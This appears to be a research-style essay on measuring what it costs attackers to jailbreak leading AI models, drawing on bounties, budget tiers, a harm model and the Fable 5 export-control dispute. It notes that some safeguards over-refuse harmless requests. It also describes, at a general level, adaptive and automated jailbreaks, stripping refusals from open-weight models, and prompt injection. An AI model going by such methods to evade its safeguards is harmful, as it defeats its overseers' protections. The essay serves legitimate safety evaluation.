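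They want developers to publish their grading rules and let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed. The independent organisation they propose would eventually receive reports, alert every affected developer, pay the finders and publish statistics. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has handled software flaws in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool works only if developers choose to respond.

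Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how they treat testers. But the proposal would also make the rewards a far more useful measure of attacker cost. If the statistics showed that hundreds of people had tried for a $50,000 reward and none had collected it, outsiders would have a lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak, though a debatable one.

### Do jailbreaks have a market price?

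Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market if no legal channel pays well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave repeat the warning and mention that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, but they give no prices. The bounties are a poor guide to black-market prices because they reflect what a developer will pay for a report, which is not what a criminal buyer wants.

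How much a criminal would pay for a jailbreak depends on his alternatives. Finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 outside biology costs $102 to $206 in usage fees, according to FAR.AI's figures, so a buyer who already has the tools has little reason to pay much more. If an open-weight model is good enough for his purpose, he doesn't need a jailbreak at all. A seller can therefore charge a high price only for a jailbreak of a well-protected model that can do something the others can't.

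Jailbreaks are also hard to sell, because a buyer can copy the text and resell it, and the developer may block it the next day. A seller can get around the copying by selling access to a jailbroken model and keeping the method secret. The price of that access would be a poor measure of what the jailbreak cost to find. Suppose a seller spends $4,500 finding a jailbreak, like the lone attacker in the earlier example, and signs up 300 customers before the developer patches the flaw. Discovery then costs him $15 per customer. With 3,000 customers, it costs $1.50. A low subscription price could mean that the jailbreak was easy to find or that the service was popular, and the customer would have trouble telling which.

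Such a service may not involve a jailbreak. The seller could run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and advertise it as something better. The price would then cover computing and profit, but not the cost of discovering a jailbreak. The rents for the exploit kits that Allodi found on RuMarket are a poor guide to discovery cost for similar reasons.

The price in an exclusive sale would be more informative. A finder who could collect $50,000 from OpenAI has no financial reason to sell the same jailbreak to a single criminal for less. But she might sell it and also claim the reward, as Ozment feared for software, letting the criminal use the jailbreak until OpenAI patches it. If she can't get into the programme, she can't collect the $50,000 and may accept any price that covers her work.

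Jailbreaks also have legal middlemen. Gray Swan pays contestants with its sponsors' money and runs private contests for developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. 0DIN, the bug-bounty programme with its own severity scale, also deals in jailbreak reports. A developer's payment to such a firm would cover checking and organising as well as the search, so it wouldn't equal the discovery cost either.

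The standing rewards are for biological jailbreaks, where a buyer is more likely to want to cause harm than to make money. If a black market in jailbreaks develops, it is more likely to start with cyber jailbreaks, because criminals can make money from them directly and the open programme on Fable 5 apparently pays nothing for reporting them.

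## Whether a higher cost prevents misuse

Developers make jailbreaks expensive in the hope that attackers will give up. This assumes that attackers weigh the cost of an attack against what they would gain, that the cost testers measure is the cost attackers face, that attackers have no cheaper way to get the same help, and that the added cost is more than they can or will spend. If any of these assumptions is false, a safeguard can do well in tests and still fail to prevent misuse.

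### Attackers who don't count the cost

A terrorist isn't after loot, so we can't use the thief model to predict when he would give up, but he still has limited money and time. If he can raise only $2,000 and the jailbreak costs $14,200, he can't pay for it, however willing he is. The argument therefore works with the weaker premise that attackers have limits. But this makes the developer's job harder, because the jailbreak has to cost more than everything the terrorist can raise, not just more than a thief's loot.

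The gain from a jailbreak also grows as models improve. In an earlier RAND study, people struggled with hacking exercises even when they had an AI assistant, and the assistant's benefit was too small to be statistically significant. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that newer AI agents, given little guidance, solved each of the same exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People will pay more to jailbreak a model that can do the hacking itself than one that gives them hints they can't use, so a cost that was high enough to deter them last year may no longer be enough.

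### Whose cost did the testers measure?

An attacker may pay much less than the testers did, for instance by using a published jailbreak. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on protecting a model's parameters from theft, makes a similar point about states. An analyst may estimate that a browser exploit costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already maintains such exploits pays far less for each additional attack. A criminal group with a good collection of jailbreaking techniques has the same advantage.

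Testers can partly correct for this by using the same options as an attacker. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) recommend that the red team keep working after the model's release, search the internet for jailbreaks, and have enough money to buy them on the dark web if a novice could. The measured cost would then be the lowest cost of finding, copying or buying a jailbreak. They also suggest that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops to what a novice might pay. That would take some jailbreaks out of circulation, but it would also give sellers a rich customer and a reason to find more.

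### What attackers can spend

RAND's report sorts attackers into five tiers by their people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The table compares the tiers' budgets with two of FAR.AI's estimates. The first is $581, the most an attacker who screens his attempts would expect to pay for any universal jailbreak FAR.AI found. The second is $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

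| Attacker | People and time | Budget | $581 as a share of budget | $14,200 as a share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | one person, several days | $1,000 | 58% | 1,420% |
| Professional hacker, opportunistic attack | one person, several weeks | $10,000 | 6% | 142% |
| Crime syndicate or well-funded terrorist group | ten people, several months | $1 million | 0.06% | 1.4% |
| Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 0.006% | 0.14% |
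| Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | under 0.001% | 0.001% |

Attackers in all five tiers can afford to jailbreak the weaker models. A cost of $14,200 would shut out the amateur and the lone professional, but a crime syndicate could easily afford it. The lone professional could also pay if the true bound for an attacker who screens is closer to $1,100, as the calculation from FAR.AI's formula suggested.

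Measuring cost in hours leads to a similar conclusion. The bounty results for Anthropic's strongest published filter system implied an average of more than 580 hours per universal jailbreak. That is about 73 eight-hour days for one person, well beyond the several weeks RAND assumes for a lone professional. Ten people could do the same work in just over seven days.

The tiers don't fit jailbreaks well, because RAND designed them for hackers who break into a company and steal files. A terrorist group with $1 million may have nobody who knows how to jailbreak a model. The budget also has to cover the whole operation, and the jailbreak may be a small part of it. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A $14,200 jailbreak would take at least 47% of a novice's money before they bought any equipment.

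Comparing budgets with an average cost also leaves out attackers who succeed for less than the average. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,200 on average and each dollar spent has the same chance of success. An amateur who stops after $1,000 still succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−1,000/14,200), or 6.8%. If 100 amateurs try, about seven will succeed, and the chance that all of them fail is less than 0.1%. So the cost won't keep out amateurs as a group, even though it will probably stop any one of them. The developer's best defense is to detect them, since 100 people making thousands of suspicious requests should give it plenty of warning.

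### Ten hours against a weapons project

In the case of biological weapons, sceptics object that a day or two of jailbreaking won't deter someone prepared to spend months on failed experiments. A weapons project might take six months, or 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week. Ten hours of jailbreaking, somewhat more than the expert needed in AISI's best-known test, would add about 1%.

One reply is that newer classifiers take much longer to defeat. If the average for biological questions is now more than 580 hours, a jailbreak would lengthen the same project by more than half. A second reply is that ten hours is how long an expert takes. Many would-be attackers have never jailbroken anything, and AISI expects them to need far longer than its staff.

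The reply about skill is weaker than the reply about classifiers. Unskilled attackers can use jailbreaks that others have published, and anyone capable of learning difficult laboratory work can presumably learn to jailbreak a model. They could also hire an expert, but they would then have to show a stranger their questions. The reply about classifiers applies mainly to biology and to attackers who need many answers. For cyberattacks, AISI's team still found universal jailbreaks of leading models within hours in 2026, so the sceptics' objection still holds there, at least for skilled attackers.

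### Cheaper routes to the same help

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will usually try several others, until he settles for something less ambitious, attracts attention or finds a model he can break. His real cost is therefore the lowest cost of jailbreaking any model that can give the help he wants.

Suppose an attacker wants malicious code that Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 can both write. FAR.AI put the cost of jailbreaking Grok at less than $300. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as hard to jailbreak, the attacker could still jailbreak Grok for the same price. The extra protection matters only for tasks that Grok can't do. The leaderboard's large spread between models is therefore a much better measure of how well each developer protects its own model than of how well the public is protected.

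An attacker can also use an open-weight model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the refusal training from the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, for less than $200. Today's largest open-weight models are many times bigger and would cost more to retrain, and the attacker also has to rent hardware to run them. But he pays for the removal only once, no developer can ban him afterwards, and he can share the altered model with anyone.

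An attacker who uses an open model instead of a closed one gives up some capability. AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months, based on outside data up to 2025. If the gap stays that size, a strong safeguard on a closed model mostly delays attackers until similar help is available without one. A few months can be valuable if, for example, software companies use them to repair the flaws that the new model finds. The delay is less useful against a biological threat if nobody can develop a vaccine that quickly.

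The internet is an alternative to AI models, but it is clearly worse for some tasks. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. The result suggests that denying novices access to a model would hinder them, although writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out.

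Developers of open-weight models can't rely on refusals, but they can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that an attacker has less to unlock. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, by filtering out documents related to biological threats and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections could withstand. Filtering didn't noticeably harm the filtered models' other abilities.

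An attacker would therefore have to collect a large amount of specialised text instead of merely undoing some training, which makes filtering a far more durable protection than refusals. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker who has the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, can partly get around the filtering. The models were also small. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because much of the relevant skill comes from ordinary programming.

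### From attacker effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could estimate harm from the measured effort. This estimate is the core of their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In their example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its model, with safeguards, adds less than a certain amount of expected harm.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the path from an idea to an attack. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each has gotten the model to fulfill after a given amount of time. An answer as helpful as one from a model without safeguards scores 1, and a useless one scores 0. To save time, red-teamers keep their accounts even when they would normally lose them, and the developer adds the time a second team needed to get around the identity checks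 and open a new account.

The expected harm per year is

harm = a × D × average of p(t)

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, and p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. The average covers everyone who tries, since some people give up much sooner than others. The developer calculates the harm with no model, with an unprotected model, and with a protected one.

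Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a task takes t days with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes another E days, then

p(t + E) with safeguards = p(t) without safeguards

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, and half of the attackers persist for 60 days and half for 180. With an unprotected model, an attempt has a 1% chance of success after 20 days, 4% after 60 and 10% after 180. The safeguards add two days for every day of useful work, so a 60-day attempt achieves only as much as a 20-day attempt with an unprotected model.

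| | No model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 60 days | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Success after 180 days | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | 0.5% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $70 million | $25 million |

The unprotected model adds $65 million of expected harm a year, and the protected one adds $20 million. The safeguards therefore prevent 69% of the added harm.

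If an attacker spends two days finding a universal jailbreak and can then ask whatever he likes, he loses only those two days. His 60-day attempt achieves what 58 days would have without safeguards, and the expected harm returns to nearly $70 million. The sceptics' point about ten hours is correct in this model whenever the ten hours are spent only once. Safeguards prevent much more harm if they keep taking up the attacker's time, for example because the developer patches each jailbreak soon after the attacker starts using it.

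Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing after release, and to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimate is heading over the limit. They simulated a sudden universal jailbreak to see whether a month was fast enough. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The simulation doesn't show that a month is fast enough for attacks that take only days, which probably include many cyberattacks. They leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

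The dollar amounts depend on experts' guesses about the number of attempts, the damage and the chances of success, and hardly anyone has data on these. Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy model, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can choose conservative ones. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, so safeguards in the model never deter anyone from trying. If safeguards do deter people, the model underestimates their benefit.

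Relative results depend less on the assumed damage than dollar amounts do. If the damage were $1 billion instead of $100 million, every amount in the table's last row would be ten times as large, but the safeguards would still prevent 69% of the added harm.

How much harm a model adds also depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes rivals' models that already give similar help, more harm would occur without the developer's model, so the model adds less. A developer could then look safe because its competitors are careless. Still, this is the right comparison for deciding whether withdrawing one model would help.

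### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

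According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company concluded that the order was based on a report of a jailbreak. Anthropic says that Amazon researchers wrote the report and that the government then learned of it, though a passage from The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), calls it "the White House's report".

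According to Anthropic, the report claimed that the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that a second researcher had claimed a jailbreak. Officials reportedly reasoned that if people in the United States could jailbreak the model within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too.

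Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

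Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that a model that couldn't help them would be worse at its most valuable security work. She also thought that foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't restrict, would match Fable 5 within months. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

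Her description sounds milder than Anthropic's because she mentions tests of repairs and the company mentions an exploit. They may be describing the same code, since the usual way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it still works.

Anthropic then checked whether the jailbreak had given the researchers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. This isn't independent evidence, because Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but the experts also wrote in their letter that other models could reproduce the findings.

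The government's test seems to have been whether a bypass existed. No current model could stay on the market by that standard, because AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Anthropic had said it aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them very expensive to find, and had never claimed to prevent them all.

Cost alone would also have been a poor guide to how dangerous this jailbreak was. The researchers succeeded within three days of the release, so it was probably cheap. But an attacker has no reason to pay even $100 for it, because an older model gives the same help without a jailbreak. A method that unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do would be far more dangerous even if it cost $50,000, which is only 5% of the budget RAND assigns to a crime syndicate.

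The government had some reason to be cautious. The report showed what a few researchers had obtained in a few days, and a determined attacker might have obtained much more with the same method. Fable 5's safeguards were also protecting a model that was unusually good at hacking, and a serious cyberattack could be over before anyone had properly measured the cost of a jailbreak. These are good reasons to investigate quickly, but weaker reasons to shut down a model before comparing the reported results with what other models could do.

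Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique almost every time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about this particular technique but right that a fix would weaken the model, since Anthropic admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

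In July, Moussouris wrote that the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese AI developers, who learn partly from the outputs of American models, but hadn't slowed them down. It probably didn't slow many attackers either. Throughout the suspension, anyone who wanted the kind of help described in the report could still get it from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

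## Whether the cost of jailbreaking has risen

Anthropic's new classifier made one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 nearly useless within weeks, but a single fix doesn't show whether jailbreaking has become more expensive in general. The public evidence suggests that the cost of getting answers to biological questions from the best-defended hosted models has risen a lot since 2024. For skilled attackers who want help with hacking, the cost may hardly have risen. Most of the comparisons behind both conclusions are unfair, usually because more than one thing changed between tests.

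### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison over time needs the same unit throughout, because dollars, hours and success rates can move in different directions. Success rates also depend on the attack method. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look about equally resistant to single prompts, but attackers who adapted over a conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Testing one model with single prompts and its successor with conversations would therefore mostly measure the change of method. Hours are also hard to compare over time, because an expert with good AI tools probably gets more done in an hour now than in 2024.

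The attackers should also have the same skill and prior knowledge. The increase AISI reported, from 10 minutes to over seven hours, doesn't meet this condition because the expert could use a published attack on the first system but had to invent one for the second.

The measured cost also depends on the harm category and the threshold for success. AISI's jailbreaking times ranged from minutes to hours on one model depending on the harm category, and from hours to days on another depending on what counted as success. A tester who changes either one can therefore find a large rise or fall in cost even though the safeguards haven't changed.

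The last condition is that the models should ideally be successive flagships from one developer, run with the same settings. Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on, in which the model works through a problem before answering. That is a bigger difference than many new versions make. A tester who picks a weak model from one year and a strong one from the next can show almost any increase.

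To find out whether safeguards have improved, we should hold attackers' knowledge fixed. But Schechter's cost to break is the least an attacker would have to spend today, with everything attackers have learned since the last test. That cost can fall while the safeguards stay the same, just as DES became much cheaper to break without any change to the cipher.

For example, a team might need five hours to jailbreak a model in 2025 and still need five hours to jailbreak its successor in 2026. If the team could now jailbreak the older model in 30 minutes, the newer safeguards are ten times as strong, but the attackers have improved by the same factor. Testers can separate the two effects by attacking the old model again whenever they test a new one, but they rarely seem to do this.

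### The available comparisons

Several of the comparisons below come from companies that sell security testing. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) counts how many of the jailbreaks known to the bug-bounty programme 0DIN worked on three Claude models. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* give each model a monthly security score out of 100. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reports AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5. Penligent, a security firm, summarises AISI's later rounds on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* provides the figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

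The last five columns show whether each comparison used the same unit, level of attacker skill and knowledge, harm category, threshold and type of model.

| Date | Source | What changed | Unit | Attackers | Harm | Threshold | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | AISI | Two leading systems, biology: 10 minutes to over 7 hours | yes | no | yes | yes | unclear |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic's bug bounty | Claude's filters: 4 universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts to none in 198,000 | yes | unclear | yes | yes | unclear |
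| April–July 2026 | The Decoder, Penligent | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, cyber: 6 hours to some within hours | roughly | partly | yes | roughly | yes |
| About May 2026 | F5 Labs | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5: score of 95 to 65 | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear | yes |
| June 2026 | Hall | Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5: 130, 91 and 11 working jailbreaks | yes | partly | unclear | unclear | roughly |
| June–July 2026 | Timm and colleagues | Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, biology: 10 universal jailbreaks to none | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
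| June–July 2026 | Timm and colleagues | Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, four other domains: as many or more | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| June–July 2026 | Timm and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol: none to none | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, cyber: 59% of jailbreak attempts refused to 91.5% | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

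Only the FAR.AI comparisons by Timm and colleagues meet all five conditions, and they cover a single version change. The only comparison that goes back to 2024 has the largest ratio, but it also has one of the most serious flaws.

### From one version to the next

FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 candidate attacks against old and new versions of three developers' models, two weeks apart. Ten of the red-teamer's 500 candidates were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5.

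The drop from ten to zero may exaggerate the improvement, because a candidate had to work on at least 54 of the 72 requests to count. One that worked on 55 requests before and 50 now would no longer count, although it would still be very useful to an attacker. But Grok 4.5 blocked most of the biology requests that FAR.AI sent without any jailbreak, so xAI has probably added or strengthened a biology filter.

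In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. For explosives and hacking, the new version was about as easy to jailbreak as the old one. The random candidates also produced more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI capped answers at 8,192 tokens in the round that tested Grok 4.3 and at 30,000 in the round that tested Grok 4.5, so the older model had less room for a complete harmful answer. The lower cap would make Grok 4.3 look safer, so it can't explain the improvement in biology. It can't explain much of the other differences either, because FAR.AI found that answers may have been cut off in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

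FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so its test can't show whether the newer models are harder to break. If one candidate jailbreak in 3,000 worked on an older model, 1,500 independent candidates would still have a 61% chance of finding nothing. If the successor were ten times as strong, the chance would be 95%. There would therefore be a 58% chance that both tests found nothing and missed the tenfold improvement. They could miss a modest decline in the same way.

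0DIN's counts do differ between the Claude models. The number of working jailbreaks fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and by another 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Hall cautions that the count of 11 for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing. If 0DIN had tested only a fifth of its collection by then, the full count might have been about 55.

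An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, so the number that work doesn't measure his cost. If he tried 500 candidate jailbreaks in random order, he would need about four tries on average to find a working one if 130 of them worked, and about 42 if only 11 did. His cost would be ten times higher in the second case but still only a few dollars, unless the developer closed his accounts along the way.

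OpenAI also reports a large improvement, from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need 2.4 attempts on average against GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.8 against Astra. But the test probably favours Astra, because attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score low.

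A test built from attacks that beat an older model can make a newer model look much stronger even when it isn't. In an extreme case, two equally strong models each fail against 10% of all possible attacks, though not the same ones. If the test contains only attacks that beat the older model, the older model fails every time and the newer one about 10% of the time. OpenAI took half of its prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to train Astra. That guards against a model that has merely memorised the attacks, but these prompts still target earlier models.

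F5 Labs' scores suggest the opposite for an earlier pair of OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 scored 95.42 in May 2026, while GPT-5.5 entered the list at 65.35. The score for a small version of GPT-5.4 also fell between editions, from 91.49 to 74.73. The model was supposedly unchanged, so the drop probably reflects new attacks in the test rather than weaker safeguards. It is hard to tell how much of GPT-5.5's low score has the same cause. FAR.AI, meanwhile, found nothing when it attacked GPT-5.5, so a model can do badly in one tester's results and well in another's.

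### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

A series that reports the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts comes much closer to measuring attacker cost than a single rate does. It shows how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success, regardless of what each attempt costs. Several developers' system cards from 2025 and 2026 contain such series, but the series mostly concern prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or document hijacks an AI agent that reads it.

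OpenAI's latest figures for prompt injection show a large improvement. Its models before Astra resisted 96.23% of automated attacks, and Astra resisted 99.79%, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The table applies the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to these success rates to estimate the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds.

| Chance of at least one success | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
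|---|---|---|---|
| Before Astra | 3.8% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2% | 19% |

The formula assumes that all attempts are equally likely to succeed. But some agent tasks are much easier to hijack than others, so the success rate after 100 attempts is probably lower than the table shows, at least if attackers don't learn from their failures.

These prompt injection figures don't measure the cost of a jailbreak. Someone who hides instructions in a web page doesn't need an account that the developer can close. He also wants the agent to take one particular action, rather than reliably answer a long list of questions. A developer can therefore make great progress against prompt injection without making jailbreaks any more expensive.

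OpenAI runs a comparable test for jailbreaks. Its attackers converse with the model and change their strategy in response to its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, and these attackers were quite different from the ones used to train it. This is better evidence than results on fixed prompts, because the attacks adapt to each model. However, OpenAI tests the model without the classifiers that protect it in ChatGPT, so the result covers only one of the layers an attacker has to get through.

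### What safeguards add to the cost

The clearest reason for higher costs is that some developers have spent heavily on several layers of protection. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their tests to more than a year of work on such layers. Anthropic added its classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT agent two months later. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through.

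OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that the cyber safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. The resulting increase in the cost of an attack could be much smaller or larger than tenfold, depending on what share of attempts the older safeguards blocked. If they blocked 5% of harmful attempts and the new ones block 50%, the average number of attempts per success only rises from 1.05 to 2. If the share rose from 9.9% to 99%, the average would go from 1.1 to 100.

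Some of the blocked activity is also harmless. OpenAI admits that the new safeguards get in the way of legitimate users and lets them retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. Any developer can raise the cost of a jailbreak by refusing more requests, as Anthropic did with its first filter, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic. A rise in cost is much more impressive if harmless requests get through as often as before. OpenAI reports that Astra gives fewer unsafe answers than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless requests, but the test didn't include jailbreaks.

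### Cheaper tokens and automated attackers

When token prices fall, an attack becomes cheaper even if the safeguards are just as strong. The table shows a made-up attack that uses 5,000 tokens per attempt.

| | Attempts | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2,000 | 10 million | $10 | $100 |
| Same model after a price cut | 2,000 | 10 million | $2 | $20 |
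| New model, three times as hard to break | 6,000 | 30 million | $2 | $60 |

The price cut lowers the cost of the attack by 80%, even though the attacker needs the same number of attempts. Even when stronger safeguards triple the number of attempts, the attack still costs 40% less than it did at first. Someone who looked only at the dollar cost would conclude that the new model is easier to break.

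FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 has the same weakness. If the price per attempt halved, the bound would fall to $7,100 without any new tests. It would double if a developer launched its next model at twice the price. A leaderboard meant to show a trend should therefore publish the number of attempts beside the dollar figure, or recalculate old results at current prices.

AI systems that search for attacks probably lower the cost of jailbreaking more than falling token prices do, because they replace an expert's time. Cheaper tokens also reduce the cost of automated searches, such as AISI's $330 attack on Anthropic's classifiers, more than the cost of human red-teaming, because automated searches need many attempts.

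Franco (2026) tested this kind of attack on two Anthropic models in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*. He made hundreds of thousands of attempts at 7,826 harmful goals, using four families of automated attacks. Three AI judges then voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure."

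"Reliably" is a strong word for attacks that usually failed, and individual successes are not the same as a universal jailbreak. But the contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks fits FAR.AI's results, in which none of 1,500 fixed attacks worked on the same two models. This contrast suggests that safeguards have made copied attacks much less useful and adaptive attacks only somewhat less useful.

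Automation helps defenders too. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and it credits this training for much of Astra's improvement. It also planned to continue its automated search for jailbreaks after releasing GPT-5.6. That search had already used more computation than most attackers could afford.

### Why smarter models aren't much harder to jailbreak

When Davies started this work, some people expected the problem to shrink as models got smarter, because a smarter model would understand what an attacker was trying to do. AISI tested this with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

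More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the R² was only 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.3). AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands things that the weaker AI monitoring it doesn't.

The competition compared different models rather than one developer's models over time, and it didn't test universal jailbreaks. GPQA is also a narrow measure of capability. Still, later scores fit the same pattern. F5 Labs (2026) found in July that the latest flagship models scored between roughly 38% and 53% on capability, but between 16 and 93 on security. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but scored only 46.58 on security. A developer that makes a more capable model without investing in safeguards shouldn't expect jailbreaks to become more expensive.

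### The case that the cost has risen

Published attacks that once jailbroke a leading model in minutes now mostly fail on the best-defended ones. No single comparison proves much, but several testers using different methods got results consistent with this. FAR.AI found no jailbreaks of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with its fixed attacks, 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked less often on each new Claude model, and disguised requests had nearly stopped working in Franco's tests. The change has probably set back amateurs who copy posted attacks more than any other attackers.

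The best evidence that jailbreaking has become harder comes from biology. Even if half or more of AISI's 40-fold increase in attack time came from the loss of a public attack, developers deserve credit for blocking it. The improvement has also spread to more developers. By July 2026, FAR.AI's attacks produced no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four developers' flagship models, including the two that were weak in everything else. An attacker choosing among those models can no longer avoid the extra work by picking Grok, as he apparently could with Grok 4.3.

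This argument has limits. Seven hours is not much time for someone with the right skills, and an attacker can still use an open-weight model instead. Rising rewards add little support for it, since OpenAI may have doubled its bounty to attract more testers.

### The case that it hasn't

By Schechter's definition, the failures of amateurs and fixed attacks don't count if experts still succeed quickly. AISI's team found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then added new classifiers, but the team still found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. Penligent stresses that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks with software tools, which made them more useful to an attacker than jailbreaks that produce only a few forbidden answers.

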